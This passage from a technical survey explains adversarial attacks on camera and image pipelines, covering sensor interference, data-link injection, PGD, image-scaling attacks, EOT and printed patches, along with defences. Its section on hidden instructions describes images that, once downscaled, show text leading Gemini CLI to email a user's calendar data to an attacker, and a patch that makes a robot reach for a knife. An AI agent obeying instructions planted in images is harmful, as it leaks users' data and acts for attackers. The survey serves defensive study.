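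The group reproduced the effect on seven cameras, then simulated it on existing driving and surveillance footage to test object detectors. With the most effective settings, the attack hid up to 75% of the objects the detectors had found. The test was neither fully physical nor fully digital, because it combined real measurements of the bands with simulated attacks on video.

The laser's light enters through the lens along with the light from the scene, so the attack is physical if we classify it by where it enters the imaging pipeline. But the scene contains no stripes. The stripes in the image form because the sensor reads its rows in sequence, and a sensor that exposes all its rows at once would not produce them.

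### Interference inside the sensor

An attacker can also change the image after the light has done its work but before the camera has turned it into numbers. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, did this with radio waves. A CCD (charge-coupled device) is a type of sensor still common in scientific and industrial cameras. It exposes all its pixels at once, then moves their charges one after another to a single unit that amplifies and measures them. The circuits act as unintended antennas, so radio waves can add to the charge on the way. The measured brightness of a pixel is

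Y = g(C + M),

where C is the charge produced by light, M the charge added by the attacker and g the amplifier's gain. M cannot be negative, so the attacker can brighten pixels but not darken them, and cannot brighten one that is already at its maximum.

Because the charges arrive one at a time, a radio signal that varies at the same rate can brighten individual pixels, which gives the attacker much finer control than the laser does. Timing is again difficult because the attacker does not know when the sensor starts reading a frame, so the pattern may land in the wrong place or spread over two frames. The pattern's colours also change, because the added charge falls on pixels with different colour filters.

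The four-pixel model from earlier, with weights 3, −1, 1 and −3, shows how much these limits can matter. A digital attacker can raise the score by 8ε, but one who can only brighten pixels can raise it by at most 4ε, by brightening the first and third. If that pattern shifts by one pixel, it brightens the second and fourth instead and lowers the score by 4ε.

In one test, Köhler and colleagues injected an image of a conference banner into a camera clearly enough for a commercial image-recognition service to read the text. The camera was in a dark box at close range, so there was no real scene to obscure the banner. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later injected greyscale and coloured images into CCD cameras under normal light.

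Köhler and colleagues call this a post-transducer attack because it acts after the transducer, the component that converts light into electricity. A pre-transducer attack uses light, for example from a laser. A post-transducer attack is not necessarily digital. The CCD attack bypasses the lens, but its effect must still pass through the amplifier, the conversion to numbers and the whole ISP.

The same interference had no usable effect on the two CMOS cameras that Köhler and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the design of CMOS sensors, which measure charge within each pixel instead of sending it along a shared path. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues later used interference to disturb the transmission of image data from the sensor. They produced glitches in eight camera systems and could control the glitches' position, width and number.

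When interference makes the processor lose a row of data, the ISP fills in missing colours from the wrong neighbouring pixels and creates coloured strips. Later pipeline stages can therefore add to a perturbation as well as weaken it.

In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to produce translucent red, green and blue bands in images from a CMOS sensor, without any loss of data. They infer that the interference acts directly on the pixels but have not established how, so the exact stage it affects remains uncertain. The bands remained after ISP processing and lowered the mean average precision of all six object detectors tested by 3.9 to 14.8 points. One detector found 55.5% of the objects instead of 75.0%, although a larger share of its boxes were correct. The interference and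 the camera were real, but the street scenes were pictures on a display.

*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that shows why the stage matters in practice. Many sensors include some pixels that the manufacturer has covered to block light, and the camera uses their readings to correct for electronic noise. The defence raises an alarm when these readings exceed a threshold. An attacker who alters many rows has to stay below the threshold in every one. If the chance of doing so were 90% in each row, and the rows were independent, the chance of getting through 50 rows undetected would be about 0.5%.

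In the best conditions, the detector had an area under the ROC curve of 99.6%, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 99.6% of the time. But it can only detect attacks that disturb the covered pixels. A phone screen, a lens sticker or a laser changes only the light that reaches the uncovered ones, so the detector should miss all three.

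Interference can also enter through a camera's power supply, as in *CamPI*, where it adds stripes to the image. The paper's title calls the results "physical adversarial examples". The attacker changes neither the scene nor the light, so "physical" here refers to the interference that carries the attack.

### Changes on the data link

Image data are already digital when they leave the sensor for the processor. An attacker who reaches the link between the two can attach a device that changes the data. Ideguchi (2025) describes such an attack on a vehicle and notes that it assumes the image data carry no integrity code, a value computed from the data that lets the receiver detect later changes. An integrity code could expose tampering on the link, but not the effects of a sticker, a laser or interference inside the sensor, because the sensor would compute a valid code for the already altered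 image.

In *Experimental Study of Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface*, Oyama, Okura and colleagues injected a small mark at a fixed place in images of handwritten digits. The model had a backdoor, meaning it had been trained to give a wrong answer whenever the mark appeared. A backdoor is a different weakness from the one adversarial examples exploit, but the experiment shows how precisely an attacker can place a change through the sensor interface. The injected mark triggered the backdoor 91% of the time, compared with 18% for conventional tampering with the input. Unlike a mark on a photographed object, an injected mark keeps the same size and position when the camera's viewpoint changes.

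This attack changes bits on the link, usually before the ISP has processed them. Unlike an edit to the finished image, the perturbation can therefore still be altered by demosaicing, denoising and compression. The attacker also needs physical access to the hardware. Kühr and colleagues rate a later attack by the same group as low risk because, although its possible impact is major, it requires specialised equipment and several experts.

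### When the scene is a web page

Some AI agents browse the web by passing screenshots to a model. Suppose an attacker places an advertisement on a page that such an agent visits. The advertisement is a file, and no light or camera is involved, so the carrier is entirely digital.

An attacker who places an advertisement on a web page is in a similar position to someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, even though the attack is entirely digital. The attacker controls every pixel of the advertisement but not the whole screenshot. The browser decides where the advertisement appears and how large it is, draws other content around it, and may show only part of it. Software may then shrink the screenshot before the model receives it. An attacker who edits the saved screenshot avoids the browser's steps and can also change the rest of the page.

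Those steps are more predictable for the web page than for a road sign. A browser generally draws the same page the same way under the same settings, so an attacker can run a copy of the browser and compute P₂ almost exactly for a given window size, without modelling ink, lighting or sensor noise. A change of a single brightness level could survive if the advertisement appears at its original size. The main uncertainty is which window size and zoom the agent uses, and the attacker could optimise over a range of them, as in EOT.

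Classifying attacks by whether the attacker acts before or after the capture separates the advertisement from the edited screenshot, and the split reflects the access and control each attacker has. A definition of "physical" that required a light sensor would put both in the same category.

### Four layers and eight classes

Kühr and colleagues offer a finer classification, based on the 42 security papers they reviewed. They sort attacks into eight classes and divide the pipeline into four layers. The physical world is everything in front of the camera. The sensor layer includes the lens, the sensor and any processing on the sensor chip. The data preparation layer is mainly the ISP, and the application layer contains the models and other software that use the images.

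| Class | Examples | Layer affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic physical | Images from a projector or display | Physical world, sensor |
| Static physical | Prints, stickers, 3D-printed objects | Physical world, sensor |
| Targeted light | Lasers that blind a camera or change how a traffic light looks | Physical world, sensor |
| Invasive environmental influence | Sound that moves a lens, radio interference | Sensor |
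| Rolling shutter | Flickering light that marks bands of rows | Sensor |
| Image processing | Data injected on the link, images whose content changes when software resizes them | Sensor, data preparation, application |
| Digital distortion | Perturbations computed for the model's input | Application |
| Timing | Inputs that slow the system down | Application |

Kühr and colleagues also record each attack's entry point separately from the layer where it takes effect. Of the 38 attacks they rate, 32 enter through the physical world, but only 14 of those take effect there. Another 14 take effect in the sensor layer, two in data preparation and two in the application layer. Labelling all 32 "physical" hides that more than half depend on something later in the pipeline, such as a rolling shutter or a particular image signal processor, and may fail on a camera with a different design.

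Their entry point differs slightly from the stage defined above. It is where the attacker's influence comes from, so a sticker on a sign and radio interference with a CCD both enter through the physical world, even though the interference bypasses the lens. Knowing the entry point helps in judging what access an attacker needs, but not in determining which parts of the pipeline the perturbation must survive.

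Kühr and colleagues' eight classes mix several criteria. "Static" and "dynamic" describe how easily the attacker can change the pattern, "targeted light" describes the carrier, and "timing" describes the effect. This leads to some surprising placements, such as listing an attack that uses black lines on a road under digital distortion. That label fits how the researchers tested the attack, which was in a driving simulator. Wei and colleagues, in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, list the same attack as physical, which fits what an attacker would do on a real road.

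Wei and colleagues divide attacks into digital and physical, and count interference with the lens as physical. They place lens stickers in a category called "disturb camera imaging", along with an attack aimed at particular ISPs that Kühr and colleagues assign to data preparation. Wei and colleagues restrict the category to attacks that exploit optical principles and leave the camera's hardware working normally, so radio interference has no clear place in it. An attack that disrupts cameras with sound appears elsewhere, where they discuss how much the attacker knows about the target.

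Another survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, groups stickers on lenses with stickers on objects. A sticker on a lens is always blurred and affects every image, while a sticker on a sign can be in focus and affects only images of that sign. Grouping them still makes sense if attacks are classified by what the attacker has to print. Kühr and colleagues' review doesn't include lens stickers, though they would clearly fit in its sensor layer.

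Sorting attacks into four layers also shows gaps in the research that would be hard to see if they were only divided into digital and physical. Only four of the 38 attacks take effect in data preparation, although every camera image passes through that layer. Kühr and colleagues also found no attack or defence that dealt with the sensor's colour filters, and no paper devoted solely to defending the sensor layer. The detector based on covered pixels has since begun to fill the gap in sensor defences.

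## Changing the pixels after capture

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel exactly and tailor the change to one photograph. Nothing random happens after the edit, so an attacker who has copies of the model and its preprocessing software can test the attack in advance and know the result.

This control makes very small changes useful. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains why for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by εmn. Larger images have more inputs, so the same budget ε raises the score more. If ε is one brightness level (1/255) and m is 0.1, the score rises by about 1.2 for a 32×32 colour image and by about 59 for a 224×224 one.

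Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the score only 1/√n as far as the attacker's changes, or about a 55th as far for the smaller image. Neural networks are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Goodfellow's group changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about one brightness level.

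### Projected gradient descent

The gradient at the original image shows which way to move each pixel, but in a real network it is reliable only over a short distance. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow's group introduced, ignores this and takes a single step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

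xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y the true label, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection, which returns the image to the allowed range. Despite the word "descent", an untargeted attack climbs, because the attacker wants a higher loss on the true label. For an l∞ budget, the procedure is:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
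2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
4. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
5. Project: if a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
6. Clip: if a value is below 0 or above 255, set it to 0 or 255.
7. Repeat from the second step.

The table shows one update applied to three made-up pixel values. The budget is 8 brightness levels and the step is 2, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs.

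| Pixel value | Original | Before the update | Gradient | After the step | After projection | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 107 | +0.80 | 109 | 108 | 108 |
| B | 60 | 57 | −0.02 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −0.30 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Value A was already 7 levels above its original, so the budget allows only one more. B has a gradient one fortieth the size of A's but moves just as far. The l∞ norm limits each value separately, so changing B less would not allow a larger change to A. C's step is within the budget but would make it darker than black, so it stops at 0.

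An l2 budget limits the combined change across all pixels. The attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, then projects the perturbation onto an l2 ball (*NERO-Net*, 2026). Pixels that affect the loss more therefore change more.

The random start helps because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found many different peaks of similar height and conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher ones. More steps also strengthen the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

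### Uploaded images and image-scaling attacks

An image usually changes again after the attacker edits it. A service that accepts uploads often shrinks each picture to the size its model requires and may compress it again. VGG19, a widely used classifier, takes images of 224×224 pixels, so a photograph of 4,000×3,000 pixels is reduced to about 0.4% of its original pixel count. Both steps can weaken a faint pattern, as the blur did in the four-pixel example, unless the attacker accounts for them when calculating the pattern. Resizing is easy to account for because it is usually just a weighted sum of pixels. Compression is harder because it involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so the attacker has to approximate it.

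An attacker can also target the resizing step. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced image-scaling attacks, in which a file shows one picture at full size and a different one after software shrinks it. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explained why these attacks are possible.

Scaling software computes each pixel of the small image from a window of pixels in the large one. Let β be the scaling ratio, meaning how many times longer each side of the large image is, and let σ be the width of the window. If β is greater than σ, the windows have gaps between them, and the pixels in those gaps don't affect the result. The fraction of pixels that do affect it is at most (σ/β)². The table gives this bound for a 1,120×1,120 image shrunk to 224×224, so β is 5. The window widths are those in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library.

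| Scaling method | Window width σ | Largest share of pixels that count |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies one pixel) | 1 | 4% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 16% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 64% |
| Area (averages every pixel) | 5 | 100% |

With nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker can write a picture of a dog into 4% of the pixels and leave the other 96% showing a cat. At full size, the dog is only a scatter of isolated dots. After shrinking, it is the whole picture. For the other methods, the attacker solves an optimisation problem:

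find the smallest Δ such that every pixel of scale(S + Δ) is within ε of T.

The attacker starts with a harmless picture S and looks for the smallest change Δ to its file that keeps the mismatch with the hidden picture T within a limit ε.

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size, but nothing about the model. High robust accuracy doesn't protect against this attack, because the scaled picture the model receives shows a dog and the model classifies it correctly.

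Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 600 images with VGG19. The model's top predictions for the shrunken image matched the hidden picture in nearly every case, with a low of 87% for one scaling method. They also asked 36 people what they could see in full-size attack images. With the TensorFlow and OpenCV libraries, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. An attacker can raise the ratio by submitting a larger image. With the bilinear and bicubic methods in the Pillow library, participants always noticed the hidden picture. Pillow widens its window as the ratio grows, so the attacker has to change far more of the image.

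These results suggest a simple defence, which is to shrink images with a method that averages every pixel. Quiring and colleagues also proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling method uses with the median of its neighbours. An attacker would have to change about half of those neighbours to control the median. But *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most scaling defences failed against an attacker who targeted the scaling, the defence and the model together. Such an attacker may need to hide only enough of a change to mislead the model, rather than a complete picture. Detection looks more promising for complete pictures. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, reliably detected attacks that changed the entire shrunken image, even when the attacker adapted to the detector.

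#### Hidden instructions

Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said in a TU Braunschweig announcement (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the method on widely used AI products, using hidden pictures that contained written instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will process.

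In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. Shrinking the picture revealed text that led the assistant to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant didn't ask for confirmation because a connected service's default settings approved every action automatically. The method also worked on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, displayed the full-size picture while the model received the shrunken one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users what the model receives, and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action.

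Later studies disagree about how often such attacks work. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts the hidden instructions according to the target's responses, and reports success in 84.5% of attempts across a range of scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly much lower rates. Zhao, Ji and colleagues used an image generator to work lettering into detailed textures such as foliage and woven fabric. An attack succeeded if a model read the text in the shrunken image but not in the 512×512 original. The table gives the average success rate on four commercial models.

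| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64×64 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the 64×64 setting as a stress test, and the low rates at 224 and 336 pixels are probably closer to those on a typical service. Models also did not always obey the text they read. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, only about 4% of tests ended with an AI agent doing what the attacker wanted. But Trail of Bits first worked out which scaling method each product used and built its images to match, so a low average for general-purpose images does not mean a particular product is safe.

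### Who can edit the pixels

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) argue that a realistic attacker controls a system's surroundings but not its internal sensors or data. This assumption is reasonable for a car, whose camera feeds its own computer, but much less so for a service that accepts pictures from strangers.

| Attacker | What the attacker can edit | What happens to the image afterwards |
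|---|---|---|
| Someone who uploads a file | Every pixel of the file | Often resizing and compression, sometimes human review |
| Malware on the device | Frames on their way from the camera to the model | Often resizing |
| Insider | Stored images, or the model's input itself | Possibly nothing |

The uploader has the least control but does not need to break into anything or know how the model works. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, attack models that answer questions about images, and they see only the text of the answers. Their method blanks out each part of an image in turn and ranks the parts by how much the answer changes. It then replaces the highest-ranked parts with noise, one after another, and uses further queries to adjust the noise until the answer is wrong. Uploaded images can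 also fool commercial models that the attacker has never queried.

An attacker can alter frames on the device before they reach the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called HitM, which intercepts a camera's data before the operating system processes them. Malware could make similar changes later, in software. With live video, though, it would have to compute each change before the next frame arrived or use one change for many frames. Reusing a change gives up the advantage of fitting the perturbation to a single image.

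Only an insider, or malware with equally deep access, can edit the exact array that enters the model. Most PGD experiments assume this access.

### Why not replace the whole image?

An attacker who can edit every pixel of a camera image on a car's computer could also replace the whole image with a picture of an empty road, so small, carefully computed changes seem like wasted effort.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a broader version of this objection. Most papers on defences assume that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only up to a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to accept those rules, and did not find one. They point out that knocking over the stop sign is easier than computing a subtle change, needs no knowledge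 of machine learning and always works. They sort attackers by the limits those attackers actually face.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | None found |
| The original content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
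| The input must deliver a payload | Spam or malware |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it made about 13 times as many errors.

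Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with this part of the argument. He thought security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. How much ordinary accuracy to give up then depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison the paper reproduces, one defended model was worth choosing over an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks of the kind tested.

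Part of the objection does not apply to uploads. Someone who posts an abusive picture of a particular person cannot swap it for another picture, because the attack is pointless unless that person is recognisable. Someone streaming the pirated boxing match likewise has to show that match. But these attackers still don't need to make their changes subtle, since viewers of a free stream will put up with odd cropping or a large border.

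Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing a handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry's group that had stayed more than 89% accurate against PGD within its budget. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to zero, although the digits were still readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the classifier, typically after six attempts. Uploads therefore give researchers good reason to study attacks on pixels, but little reason to limit those attacks to a small budget.

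Human review gives attackers a better reason to hide their changes, because a person who looks at the same file would notice a substituted picture. Quiring and colleagues make this point about image scaling, where overwriting the harmless picture would be easy to detect. The Gemini CLI attack relied on the user choosing to submit the picture, which few people would do if they could read the instructions in it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) notes the reverse case, in which an automatic filter passes a file as harmless but people could see forbidden content in it.

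Still, the reviewer in these cases usually has no original to compare with the file. The picture only has to not look suspicious, which puts it in Gilmer's third category, and an attacker could meet that condition with changes much larger than the usual perturbation budgets allow.

Worst-case testing justifies small budgets even without a plausible attacker. If no change within the budget can alter a model's output, neither malware nor accidental noise of that size can. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes PGD as the standard reference attack for such tests under the l∞ norm. However, many early results overstated robustness. According to the same paper, Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, to 49 published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 30 percentage points lower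 for eight.

Models have improved even so. The network from Mądry's group scored 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8 levels. With the same budget, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 75.28% of images right under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, the 30 models Bunzel lists average 46.69% with half that budget.

Researchers disagree about what can be inferred about security from such figures. Goodfellow intended small limits on pixel changes as a simplified problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the solutions have not carried over, because the best ones mostly optimise for the test itself, and their experiment with background pixels supports them. A worst-case test is good evidence of how a model responds to small changes, but an attacker who can make large changes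 has no reason to stay within the test's limit.

### What a signature can prove

Signing images in the camera can block many post-capture edits without requiring a more robust model. The camera computes an integrity code from the image and signs it with a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one pixel has changed by one level, so it catches a faint PGD perturbation as well as a complete substitution. If the signed data includes a time or frame number, the receiver can also reject an old, genuine image that an attacker resends.

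The protection covers only the path between signing and checking. If malware alters a frame before the camera signs it, the altered frame gets a valid signature, and an insider can still edit the image after the check. Ordinary resizing and compression also invalidate the signature, so the receiver has to check the original file before shrinking it. Signatures would help a public upload service only if it refused unsigned pictures, which would exclude drawings, screenshots and most edited photographs.

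A valid signature shows that a particular camera produced the data and that nobody has changed the data since. It cannot show whether anyone tampered with the scene. A photograph of a stop sign with adversarial stickers passes the check because nobody has altered the photograph itself. An attacker could also display a digitally altered image on a screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The new photograph would pass too, but the attack would then be physical.

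## Changing the scene before capture

The standard digital attack, a faint pattern over the whole image, rarely works for an attacker who has to change the scene. The attacker can't control the background, so physical attacks usually modify a single object, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*. Printers also can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and printing errors easily hide a change of one or two brightness levels.

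Distance then removes fine detail. The farther a camera is from a sign, the fewer pixels the sign fills, so each pixel averages light from a larger area. Neighbouring colours mix and the attack weakens, as happened when the camera blurred the four-pixel image. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect. Oblique angles, motion blur and sensor noise weaken the attack further.

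Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, showed, without printing anything, that faint patterns are fragile. They hid stop signs from a detector, Faster R-CNN, by making a different faint change to each of ten photographs. When they halved the resolution and enlarged the images again, the detector found the sign in all ten. They also computed strong, obvious patterns meant to work across many video frames. The detector found the sign in 12 of 260 frames with these patterns, and in 27 after the same resizing. They suspect that a faint pattern relies on many tiny effects adding up, which almost any disturbance disrupts, whereas an obvious one contains shapes that the network recognises.

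### Optimising for many views at once

A pattern optimised for one photograph may fail in the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimises it for a whole range of views. The attacker chooses a set of transformations T, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and decides how likely each one is. The problem is then:

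find x′ that maximises E_{t∼T}[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

Here x is the original image or surface texture, x′ is the altered one, y* is the label the attacker wants, and t(x′) is the image the model receives after transformation t. E is the average over T. The first term rises with the probability the model gives the attacker's label. The second penalises visible changes, measured in LAB, a colour system in which equal distances between colours look like roughly equal differences to people. As in the projector attacks, this penalty applies to the picture the camera would take and only indirectly to the object.

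The logarithm gives difficult views more weight. Raising the label's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 in one view adds 0.69 to that view's score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

The attacker cannot compute the average over every possible view, so EOT estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern and pass the results to the model.
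3. For each view, compute the gradient with respect to the pattern.
4. Average the gradients and change the pattern slightly in that direction.
5. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Suppose brightening one spot raises the score by 0.6 per unit of brightness in one view, lowers it by 0.5 in a second and raises it by 0.2 in a third. The average is +0.1, so the attacker brightens the spot. Averaging tends to cancel effects that depend on the exact viewpoint and keep those common to most views.

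For a solid object, each transformation includes a 3D renderer, which computes how the textured object looks in a given pose. Each pixel of the rendered image is then a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at a time. New poses were slow to compute, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

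In simulation, 1,000 altered photographs produced the attacker's label in 96.4% of random views, and 200 altered 3D objects did so in 83.4%. The group then 3D-printed two altered objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in two, and the baseball "espresso" in 59 and "baseball" in ten. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

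EOT guarantees nothing outside the range of views the attacker chose, and a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. If the range is too wide, no solution exists. For example, no pattern could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

### Colours and shapes that survive printing

Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, introduced two penalties that many later attacks add to the loss. The first is the non-printability score:

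NPS = Σ_{p̂ ∈ R(δ)} Π_{p′ ∈ P} |p̂ − p′|.

R(δ) is the set of colours in the pattern, and P is a list of colours the printer can make. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies that colour's distances from all the colours in P, then adds up the products. A colour in P adds nothing to the total because its distance from itself is zero.

Suppose a printer can make only three greys, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A grey of 0.5 scores 0, a grey of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and white, at 1.0, scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. White gets a larger penalty than 0.7 even though it is closer to a printable colour (white is 0.1 away, while 0.7 is 0.2 away). The score therefore reliably identifies printable colours, but is only a rough guide to how badly the others will print.

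The second penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} √((δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})²).

On a 4×4 grid, the penalty is about 12.7 for a black-and-white checkerboard and 3 for a pattern with a black left half and a white right half (counting only pixels that have both neighbours). Both patterns contain equal amounts of black and white. The penalty favours patterns like the second, which would stay mostly intact through a blurry camera, while the checkerboard would turn grey.

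Total variation favours gradual changes of colour, whereas Bagley and colleagues built patches from areas of uniform colour with sharp edges. At each step, their method groups the patch's pixels into such areas, and the optimisation adjusts both the colours and the boundaries. They tested the patches digitally on a person detector, YOLOv2, and measured average precision, which falls as the attack gets stronger. Random noise reduced the score from 100 to 92.23, a well-known earlier patch reduced it to 24.97, and their best patch reduced it to 16.28. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 areas had little effect.

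In the same tests, a patch that Bagley and colleagues trained without the non-printability score left average precision at 44.60, so it was weaker than the earlier patch, which was trained with this penalty. This is odd because limiting the colours should not help the attacker when nothing is printed. The difference may come from chance in training, since there was only one patch of each kind.

#### Measured colours in TRAP

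An attacker can measure how colours print instead of penalising those that print badly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *TRAP*, an attack on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. The models attacked in *TRAP* first produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the object to pick up. A printed patch on the table changes this plan, so that a robot told to pick up a carrot reaches for a knife.

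Huang and colleagues printed a board of reference colours, photographed it in the real setting, and trained a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the digital one. During optimisation, this network converts the patch's colours to those the camera is likely to record. A homography, a formula that gives a flat surface the perspective of the camera's view, then warps the patch, and the software pastes it into the robot's camera images.

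Athalye and colleagues handled the same problem by adding random colour errors to EOT, because their printer's colours varied from one print to the next. The pattern then has to work across many possible colours. Measuring the colour change lets the attacker design for one expected result instead, but the measurement applies only to similar printing, lighting and cameras. The network in *TRAP* also converts each colour separately, so it cannot represent blur between neighbouring pixels or a shadow across part of the table. Huang and colleagues also use EOT, which can cover some of this variation.

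In the paper's side-by-side pictures, the simulated patch looks much closer to the photographed one after calibration. Huang and colleagues do not report how often an uncalibrated patch succeeds, so calibration's contribution to the attack is unknown.

### Stickers and clothing

Eykholt and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their stop-sign attack. Their method looks for the pattern δ that minimises

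λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E_{x_i}[J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*)].

The mask M confines the change to the stickers, J is the loss on the label the attacker wants, and T_i shifts and tilts the stickers to match the sign in photograph x_i. The average covers real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, along with cropped and brightened copies.

They chose the mask in two stages. First they optimised a pattern that could cover the whole sign, with an l1 penalty, which tends to concentrate the change in the few places where it has the most effect. Then they put sticker-shaped masks over those places and optimised again with an l2 penalty.

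The two groups disagreed about how to represent the real world. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulated transformations can miss subtle physical effects that real photographs capture. Athalye and colleagues replied that collecting photographs for every new object is expensive and that it is unclear how to extend a method based on photographs to solid objects.

A flat patch also works only from directions where the camera can see it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, put the usual range at about 50 degrees to either side. An earlier adversarial T-shirt accounted for bending cloth by warping a flat pattern, but still worked only from the front. Zhu and colleagues instead optimised clothing on a 3D model of a person, which they could render from every side.

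The attack targeted a thermal camera, which records heat, so ink would not work. The researchers instead attached squares of insulating material inside the clothes, where they appear black in a thermal image. The attacker can choose only each square's position and angle, which takes three numbers per square. The researchers also varied the simulated clothing to match thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. In real tests against the detector YOLOv9, the clothing succeeded 80.11% of the time indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Randomly placed squares succeeded 26.53% and 23.03% of the time, so most of the effect came from the arrangement.

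### The dispute over moving cameras

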